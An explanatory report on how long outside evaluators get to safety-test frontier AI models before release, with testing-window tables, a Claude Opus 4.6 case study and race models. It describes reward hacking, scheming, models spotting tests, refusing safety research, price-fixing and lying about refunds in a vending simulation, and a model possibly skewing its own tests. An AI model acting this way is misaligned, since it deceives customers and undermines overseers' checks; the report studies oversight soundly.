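# AI safety evaluation timelines and the commercial pressure to release models quickly

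## What is tested before a model is released, by whom and when

Pre-release safety evaluations are structured tests of a new AI model before the public can use it. They mainly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developer's own staff, a small number of outside organisations and some government institutes test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, tends to behave in misaligned ways or has weak safeguards. The developer considers the results when deciding whether to launch.

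Safety testing takes from a few days to several weeks and requires a version of the model close to the one that will be released. Meanwhile, competition pushes developers to launch sooner, and engineers keep changing the model until shortly before launch. Anyone who schedules the testing, or later judges whether a developer did it properly, needs to know what happened to each version and when.

### How a model reaches the public

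A developer first pre-trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This gives the model wide knowledge, but it cannot answer questions reliably until post-training. In that stage, engineers first train the model on worked examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this kind of training taught the company's models to reason at length before they answer. Post-training also produces most of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

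Throughout training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints (some sources write "snapshots"). Two checkpoints saved a week apart can behave quite differently. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains that this is because post-training goes wrong in unexpected ways and developers fix problems as they go. For example, a model might start reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Engineers can fix the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, or they can add training data in the hope of overwriting the behavior. Either way, the resulting model differs from the one a tester may have had the week before.

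The developer eventually chooses a launch candidate, the checkpoint it intends to release unless something stops the release. By then, its own staff may already be using the model for real work. This internal deployment often starts well before public release and can require its own tests. OpenAI ran alignment evaluations on Astra that could block internal use, then deployed it on a restricted basis before making it widely available to employees as a coding agent.

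Developers continue to change a model after release by shipping updates, connecting new tools and letting customers fine-tune it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, lists such changes as reasons to test again, along with outside advances, such as new agent software, that let users get more out of an old model. A test score therefore applies to one version of a model, and the product name does not reliably identify that version. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from the scores it published when they launched.

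### Capabilities, safeguards and alignment

Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or carry out a long task unsupervised. The AI Security Institute described four methods. Automated question sets, which a second model marks against expert-written rubrics, cost little to run and cover a wide range of topics. Agent tasks place the model in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. A common format is "capture the flag", where the model has to find an item that the testers have hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies take so much time and care that the institute thought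 it impractical to run them in every domain.

A low score on any of these can mean a weak model or weak testing. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its full ability through prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false negatives" for cases where poor elicitation causes evaluators to miss a dangerous capability. Testers also want a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could have answered it.

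Safeguard tests need a model with its protections switched on as they will be at launch. Those protections include the model's own refusals, classifiers that screen prompts and answers, and monitoring of accounts. Testers act as attackers and try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that read the model's replies and adjusted their next move. For a given number of attempts, *n*, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted 99% of single attacks would resist 100 in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Real attacks are not independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but more attempts do tend to find more weaknesses, and attempts take time. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production,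 so the scores measure only one layer of protection.

Alignment tests check how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it stays within its assigned task, reports honestly on its own work, and does not interfere with monitoring. The most serious possibility is scheming, which Apollo Research defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or capabilities from its developers.

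Results in this area are the hardest to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) worried that models will change their behaviour to pass. Six days after it published the Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that results may reveal little about settings other than those tested, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

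The weight given to each kind of test has shifted. For some years, the case for releasing a model rested on what it could not do. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation nonprofit METR told the newsletter Transformer, in *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. He expected that once models could do dangerous things, developers would instead argue that the models could not do them under close watch. This change has happened in cybersecurity. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI still released it, so the case for release has to rest on safeguards and alignment. Both depend heavily on post-training and on software that the developer can alter days before launch.

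### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff run the first tests and most of the later ones. They know the model and can evaluate any checkpoint without negotiating for access, but they work for the company that wants to launch it. Apollo Research has the impression that alignment teams inside developers are already very rushed and short of resources during model development, though Apollo hopes to assess training runs itself and so has a stake in that judgement.

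Outside evaluators are people or organisations not employed by the developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) specialises in testing how far models can work on their own, including on AI research. Apollo Research tests for scheming, and the nonprofit SecureBio tests knowledge and skill in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, says such groups can check the developer's own evaluations (sometimes by re-running them), study the same question with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks. To replicate a result, an assessor may need a near-identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum acknowledges are often hard to get. An assessor using independent methods can manage with a representative version of the model.

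Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Apollo Research says pre-release testing by outsiders has nevertheless "largely become standard practice", though two years earlier it was uncertain whether the idea would catch on. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research writes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. It argues for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

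Governments make up the remaining group. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release and can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. In its account of its first year, the institute judged the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify a system as safe.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a recent executive order, mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that the centre has a part in the administration's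 framework for testing frontier systems before deployment. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Readers will therefore mostly have to rely on developers' disclosures to learn what the centre tested and for how long.

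### What the developer does with the results

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. In the usual procedure, as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, internal teams first assess whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with building a chemical or biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and considers whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, tightened access to them, and monitored all its tool use for misalignment.

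Missing a capability is especially harmful under this arrangement, because if the first assessment mistakenly places a model below the threshold, nobody applies the safeguards that the framework would have required.

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before the decision on release. Each fix creates a new version of the model, and the schedule has to allow time to test that version too. Developers usually describe the tests and their results in a system card, a document published with the model, though it can give little detail about how they reached those results.

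### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe the timing of any release. Here they are for an invented model with one outside evaluator.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Access: the evaluator can first run its tests on a checkpoint | Monday 1 June |
| Final version: the developer stops changing the launch candidate | Tuesday 9 June |
| Results: the evaluator delivers its findings | Friday 12 June |
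| Decision: the developer decides to launch | Monday 15 June |
| Launch: the public can use the model | Wednesday 17 June |

The testing window is the time from an evaluator's first working access to the delivery of its results. In this example it runs from 1 June to 12 June, which is ten business days counting both the first and the last. If the evaluator can't log in until Wednesday, the window starts on Wednesday. The evaluator also has to check its results and write them up within the window, which leaves fewer than ten days for running tests. The gap between access and launch is sixteen calendar days, and citing that figure instead would make the testing time look longer.

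Decision time is the time between receiving the results and deciding to launch. A decision time of Friday to Monday includes one business day, which is long enough to read a report and meet about it, but not to retrain the model in response to a bad finding and have someone test the fix.

The date on which the developer fixed the final version also matters. The evaluator received a checkpoint on 1 June, and engineers kept changing the model until 9 June. If the evaluator tested only the original checkpoint, the later changes went untested, and all ten days of testing were on a model that the public never used. If the developer had handed over the final version on 9 June, the evaluator would have had four business days to test it and would have had to work out which earlier results still held. In either case, the developer could accurately state in the system card that the model had two weeks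 of outside testing.

### Too little time, and the wrong version

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, using basic prompts, public benchmarks and tools they already own. They usually cannot design a new test, build a scaffold suited to the model or re-run what failed. The argument is based on published evaluation reports and expert discussions, not on an experiment that varied the time. It also assumes constant staffing, so a larger team might be able to do more in the same time. As a standard for adequate time, the paper cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations.

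Charnock and colleagues concede that giving evaluators more time has a drawback, because a model may change so much during those 20 business days that the evaluator's copy no longer resembles the one the developer deploys. Waiting for the final version avoids this but puts the evaluation on what Apollo Research calls the critical path, because when a test needs the final or near-final checkpoint, each day of testing delays the release by a day.

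In the invented calendar, the evaluator would have needed access on 18 May to fit in 20 business days before 12 June, and just over three weeks of further changes would have gone untested. If the evaluator had instead had 20 business days with the final version, the developer would have had to wait until 6 July for results. With the same pauses for the decision and the launch, and ignoring public holidays, the model would have come out on 9 July instead of 17 June, and a competitor could have used those 22 days to launch first.

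## How long testers have had before recent releases

For most recent models whose testing time is public, outside evaluators had between three working days and three weeks. Few of the known testing windows reach the 20 business days in the European code of practice.

Developers and evaluators have no standard way of reporting how long testers had, so the evidence is scattered across system cards, evaluators' reports and company surveys. Two of the fuller accounts are Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. METR often describes its access when it reports on a model, as METR (2026) did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, has surveyed developers about the access they give. The longest list of testing periods is in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing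 Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post that Claude Opus 4.6 drafted and miclchen spot-checked and corrected.

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks a testing date or length whose only source is miclchen's list. Those entries are unchecked, so anyone relying on one should consult the original document. A dash means only that the table has no entry there, not that the developer or evaluator withheld the information.

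| Model and launch | Evaluator | First access | Testing window | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began August 2022† | — | — | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September† | 6 days, to 9 September† | — | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | — | Mostly a single week† | — | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week before launch | 7 days of access† | Earlier checkpoint | METR; miclchen |
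| o3, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days or three weeks† | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Four weeks before launch (10 July†) | Three weeks† | — | METR; miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AI Security Institute | 22 September | Less than a week† | Early snapshot | Future of Life Institute; miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 November† | Two weeks† | — | miclchen |
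| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AI Security Institute | Testing began 13 November | 8 days | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | — | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | — | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AI Security Institute | — | 3 working days | Early snapshot | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | — | One week for biology, one week for cyber | — | Anthropic |
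| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January | No formal assessment | Early checkpoint, and another on 26 January | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April† | 8 days, to 9 April† | Two pre-release checkpoints† | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR report of June 2026 | METR | — | — | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model in the table from the summer or autumn of 2026, so the table can't show whether testing windows have grown or shrunk since the spring. The number of days is also an incomplete measure of access. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the final checkpoint, a second version whose name suggests that OpenAI had removed its safeguards, the model's raw reasoning text, and a setup guide for OpenAI's coding scaffold. An evaluator can learn more in a week with all of that than with an older checkpoint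 alone. However, the terms required METR to get approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post.

### What "one week" can mean

CAISI had one week to test Opus 4.5, which included, in Anthropic's words, "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". An entry of one week may therefore mean as little as two days of experts probing the model.

METR wrote that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. According to miclchen, the evaluation took three of those weeks. In miclchen's account, METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator was more than two weeks and at most three. If miclchen's dates are right, METR had 17 business days from first access to preliminary results,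 and OpenAI then had three full business days before launch day to consider those results.

OpenAI had less time to consider METR's findings before releasing GPT-4.5. METR received a checkpoint of the model a week before the release and reportedly had access for seven days, so its access ended at about the time of the launch.

Test lengths are also hard to compare because sources don't always distinguish calendar days from working days. For o3, miclchen quotes 15 days from OpenAI's system card and three weeks from METR's report. These may well be the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. The AI Security Institute's test of Opus 4.5 "lasted 8 days" from Thursday 13 November, but the institute did not specify which kind of day. Eight calendar days would include six working days and end on 20 November, four days before the launch. Eight working days would end on launch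 day. Calendar days are more likely if the findings were meant to inform the release decision. In that case, the test of Opus 4.6, at three working days, had half as many. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, one of which was Good Friday.

The table also covers an unrepresentative set of releases. miclchen included only tests with a stated or approximate duration, and many models had outside testing whose length nobody published. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It's hard to say which way this biases the table, because developers have some reason to keep quiet about a short testing period and evaluators have some reason to disclose it, to explain the limits of their results.

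### Have the windows been shrinking?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. GPT-4 went through six months of testing, but testers had only days with OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved in the testing said it was less thorough than before and short of resources. Sources told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

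The Financial Times also raised two complaints about what OpenAI tested. The company had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as helping to make biological weapons. These tests involve building custom datasets, bringing in outside experts and fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to see how well it could do the dangerous task. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The second complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints that engineers later changed, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

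OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints it tested were almost identical to the released models. It said no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation does speed up tests that already exist. A developer with a question set and an automatic grader can run both on a new checkpoint in hours. Automation helps less with elicitation on an unfamiliar model, as was the case when METR tested o3. METR said it did the evaluation "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores, as quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. The previous September, METR had found that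 o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised the scores substantially during the test, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The contrast between six months and a few days is also less exact than it sounds. The six months cover all testing of GPT-4, and we can't tell from the start of recruitment in August 2022 how long any one expert had the model. For o3, some testers had a few days, while METR had about three weeks. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can give different groups access at different times. Testers felt rushed in both accounts, but they don't support a single figure for how much testing time fell.

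Testers were making the same complaint more than a year later. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't link the complaint to particular evaluators or models, so it can't be matched to rows in the table. It also reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, under a usage cap that limits how many requests they can send, so dates alone don't show how much testing they can do. If four groups shared such a connection equally for five days, each would get as much use of the model as it would from a day and a quarter with the connection to itself.

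Lawrence Chan, by then a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give pre-release access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". This dependence is one cause of short testing windows. It is also a reason to treat the public record with care, because evaluators who hope to be invited back may hesitate to complain publicly.

A fairer way to look for a trend is to follow the same evaluator at the same developer. At OpenAI, METR had six days to test o1-preview, seven for GPT-4.5, about three weeks each for o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its testing time was increasing when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting testing short. At Anthropic, the AI Security Institute had less than a week for Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. These eight figures, several of them unchecked, are too few to establish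 a trend. The releases also differ in size, and an evaluator may reasonably need less time for a modest update than for a new generation.

Two other developers have claimed longer windows. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its longest period of continuous outside access to Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than three weeks and at most five. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. These are maximums, so other testers may have had much less time. Neither company named its evaluators, so there is no evaluator's report to check the figures against, as there is from METR for GPT-5. Google's outside testers could send prompts to the model and read its replies with the safety filters off, while xAI said it had shared a helpful-only version.

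Evaluators can also use methods that depend less on any one testing period. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the capabilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. It relied on the impact of earlier systems and the trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, then checked whether the new model fitted that trend. Such a conclusion can remain useful after the next checkpoint arrives, as long as the trend holds. It does not replace close work with the developer. METR noted that a convincing assessment of whether a model might sabotage its developer could require much deeper collaboration than it had in this case.

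### Claude Opus 4.6 as a worked example

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The system card describes outside testing in enough detail to check what each group could have found in the time it had. In the card, Anthropic is also unusually open about the pressure on its staff.

The AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether an early snapshot of the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It found no instance of sabotage, but the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. These are substantial results for three days, though the institute probably didn't have to start from nothing. It had tested Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage in November, using software it had already developed.

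Three days left less time for anything new. The institute acknowledged that it had tested only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and no other route to harm. It also had reason to doubt that the model behaved naturally during testing. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, but when testers showed it one real conversation and one simulated one and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic, the institute later confirmed that its conclusions about the snapshot also appeared to hold for the final model. Anthropic does not say how the institute confirmed this or whether it did so before the launch.

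CAISI had one week each to test biology and cyber capabilities. In the cyber test, it ran hundreds of challenges, had specialists work with the model on real tasks, and discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. The passage on biology describes what CAISI set out to assess but gives no result, though there may be good security reasons for that. It is also unclear which version of the model CAISI had. Anthropic's results in the card refer to the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, but for many dangerous-capability tests it reports whichever snapshot scored highest.

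Apollo Research received one early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January. It saw no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, and it gave no formal assessment. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against misalignment. The period from 26 January to the day before the launch contained eight business days, but miclchen writes that Apollo had less time in practice than the dates suggest.

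Apollo's decision is good practice. If it had run its standard tests and reported that it found nothing, the card would have included a reassuring result backed by very little evidence. Apollo's observation also seems at odds with the AI Security Institute's low figure for how often the model mentioned being tested. Different scenarios or checkpoints could explain the difference, but short testing windows don't leave time to find out which did.

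One of the more troubling outside findings came from Andon Labs, which was mainly testing how well models run a simulated vending-machine business. In its transcripts, Opus 4.6 tried to fix prices with competitors and lied to customers about refunds. The simulation's instructions push the model hard towards profit, so the behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use, but none of the planned alignment tests by outsiders had found it.

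Anthropic's own staff were also short of time. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to catch it, and that hurried staff may accept code they don't fully understand. It judged the risk to be insignificant for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That argument is somewhat circular, since some of the evidence came through software the model had helped to repair. Staff also left out 3 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, because of infrastructure and timing constraints. This probably made little difference, as the model solved nearly all the others.

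The time participants have in a virology trial can affect its result. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days, scored 0.52 on average and made 6.6 critical errors, while those using Opus 4.5 had four days, scored 0.61 and made 5.6. Anthropic acknowledges that differences in trial conditions may account for some of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that the newer model is less dangerous. The Opus 4.6 result still supports Anthropic's conclusion, because 6.6 errors is well above the 1.8 below which it would have become concerned.

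### The review that came after the launch

Anthropic had promised a separate report on the risk that its models might sabotage work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, and said in the system card that it would follow shortly after the launch. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) began on 11 February, six days after the model's public release.

METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The process took about three weeks, most of it spent reading, asking questions and rewriting. Three working days would have left very little time for this.

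METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It wrote that its confidence rested partly on the model's having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to launch, so METR's agreement in March does not show that an outside reviewer would have been equally confident in early February.

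The review also found weaknesses in evidence that had supported the release. Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model could replace a junior researcher, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. METR pointed out that five of them had at first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, and did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch a dangerous new capability. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but METR only reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained the model.

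Late publication is not unusual, even for outside evaluations. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates its GPT-4o report 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch, and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet report 4 April 2025, at least five weeks after. Its reports on o1-preview and GPT-5 are dated the same day as those models' launches. A late report can still help customers and whoever tests the next model, but the public cannot use it to judge a model on the day it is released.

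### What a system card should state about time

One existing standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers part of this. It sets out what a developer should disclose about its tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and was written after consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under its checklist, the developer should state how long it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which is close to what the first section called decision time. The developer should also report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active during the test and any notable disagreement over what the results meant.

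Anthropic's account of how it decided to release Opus 4.6 lists every stage of the process but not how long each took. One set of teams wrote a capability report, another team criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy made the final decision. The timing item would show how long the critics had to review the report, which readers cannot learn from the account.

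In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask for the time spent interpreting results, but not for how long the testing took or when an outside evaluator first got access. They stress that the standard measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could meet the timing item by disclosing that it had allowed one day.

More recently, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Who Can Say No?* that each developer track its overall pace of development by publishing two clocks, one for the time it takes to build a system and one for the time it takes to check it. If AI speeds up building and checking does not keep up, the gap between the clocks would show it. They say one company can do this alone, since publishing the clocks reveals nothing about capabilities and does not oblige the company to slow down.

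The difficulty is deciding when the time to check and the time to build each start and end. For Opus 4.6, the time to check could be the AI Security Institute's three working days, CAISI's week, METR's three-week review, or the whole of training, during which Anthropic tested successive snapshots. The time to build could be the 73 days since the previous release or the much longer period since pre-training began. A developer free to choose these periods could make almost any ratio look respectable. Dates are harder to adjust in this way, and readers can use them to calculate whichever interval they need.

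A useful entry in a system card would take only a few sentences. For the invented release in the first section, it could read as follows:

> The evaluator had working access from 1 June to 12 June. Two of its staff tested the model on seven of the ten business days in that period, over a dedicated connection. They tested the 29 May checkpoint, with its refusal training in place and the classifiers switched off. We stopped changing the launch candidate on 9 June, and the evaluator repeated 40 of its 200 tasks on that version. It dropped a planned fine-tuning test for lack of time. It delivered its results on 12 June. On 15 June we decided to launch, and we released the model on 17 June. The evaluator has checked this paragraph and will publish its own report in July.

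## Why testing time shrinks

Testing comes late in a model's development, so earlier delays often reduce the time available for it. OpenAI wrote in its account of testing GPT-4o that most of its effective testing and risk reduction happens after pre-training. If training finishes a week late and the launch date stays the same, that week has to come out of testing or decision time. In the invented calendar from the first section, moving the evaluator's access from 1 June to 8 June and keeping every other date would cut the testing window from ten business days to five.

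The developer could delay the launch instead. Whether it does depends on what it would lose by waiting, and much of that loss depends on its competitors.

### What a delay costs

A developer earns nothing from customers for a finished model until it goes on sale, and the model loses value in the meantime. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

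New models also hold the lead only briefly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model has the highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Suppose a test takes 20 business days, or four weeks, and delays the release by that long. If a rival's next launch will end the lead on a fixed date, a model that would have led for seven weeks leads for three.

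That is close to a worst case. Epoch AI tracks leads by model, and a developer's new model sometimes overtakes its old one. Three of the five longest leads since GPT-4's ended when one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held first place for at least 119 days in 2025 with o3-pro and then GPT-5, although neither model led for more than 61 days. GPT-5 Pro then beat GPT-5 by less than half a point, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Some customers will also stay with a supplier that falls to second place, because switching takes work.

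Developers have bills to pay whether or not their newest model is on sale. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which extend years ahead. Spread evenly over ten years, a period chosen only for illustration, that would be about $1 billion a week. A four-week delay in releasing a model would postpone some of the revenue meant to pay for the chips, but it would not waste $4 billion, because Anthropic would still be using them to serve its existing models and train the next one.

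Investors have an interest in that revenue. Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the filing that precedes a public sale of shares in the US, and xAI has raised $20 billion in a single round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. OpenAI also plans to list its shares within months, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN* reported in September. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and calls this a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the companies cannot slow down because of the capital behind them. That seems too strong, because they give no example of an investor punishing a company for testing longer, and investors would lose heavily if a release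 led to a disaster.

Someone familiar with the testing of o3 told the Financial Times that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster," the person said, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs four more weeks of testing. Each can wait for the results or hurry the launch. Launching first is worth 10, launching second is worth 4, and a tie is worth 7 to each. Every hurried launch also adds an expected loss of 4, which the two companies share equally. This loss might come from a serious incident that damages trust in the whole industry. The numbers are invented and the units don't matter.

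| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If only A hurries, it gets 10 for launching first and loses 2, its half of the total loss, which leaves 8. B gets 4 for launching second and also loses 2, although it didn't hurry. If both hurry, they tie and get 7 each, but the two hurried launches cause a total loss of 8, so each company loses 4.

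If B waits, A gets 8 by hurrying and 7 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 2 by waiting. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both hurry and get 3 each, when they would have got 7 each by waiting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the frontier developers.

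Suppose instead that each company bears the whole loss from its own hurried launch, for example because a court makes it pay for the damage. If B waits, A gets 6 by hurrying (10 minus 4) and 7 by waiting. If B hurries, A gets 3 by hurrying and 4 by waiting. Waiting is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even though launching first is worth as much as before.

In both versions, hurrying earns a company 3 more in the market, so it gains from hurrying as long as it bears less than three-quarters of the expected loss of 4. If the two companies split the loss equally, each bears half. In practice a company's share could be much smaller, because most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would be people who own no part of either company.

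The size of the loss also matters. With an equal split, waiting would be the better choice if a hurried launch carried an expected loss of more than 6. Two companies in the same market may therefore behave differently because one thinks short testing is more dangerous than the other does. A company that wants to launch has a reason to estimate the loss as low, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that estimate is honest.

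The example covers only one release, whereas real developers compete again every few months. Suppose each company waits until the other hurries, then hurries every later release. A company that hurries first gains 1 once (8 instead of 7) and loses 4 on every later release (3 instead of 7). Waiting is therefore better for any company that values each release at more than a fifth as much as the one before it. That condition is easy to meet. Each company must also be able to see whether the other hurried, which is harder because developers publish few of the dates that would show it.

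Anthropic has described a similar conditional strategy for development as a whole. In an essay quoted by Lawfare, it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". The strategy fails if one release could permanently decide the race, because developers would have no later round in which to respond.

### A race with only one winner

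*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When µ is high, capability decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little.

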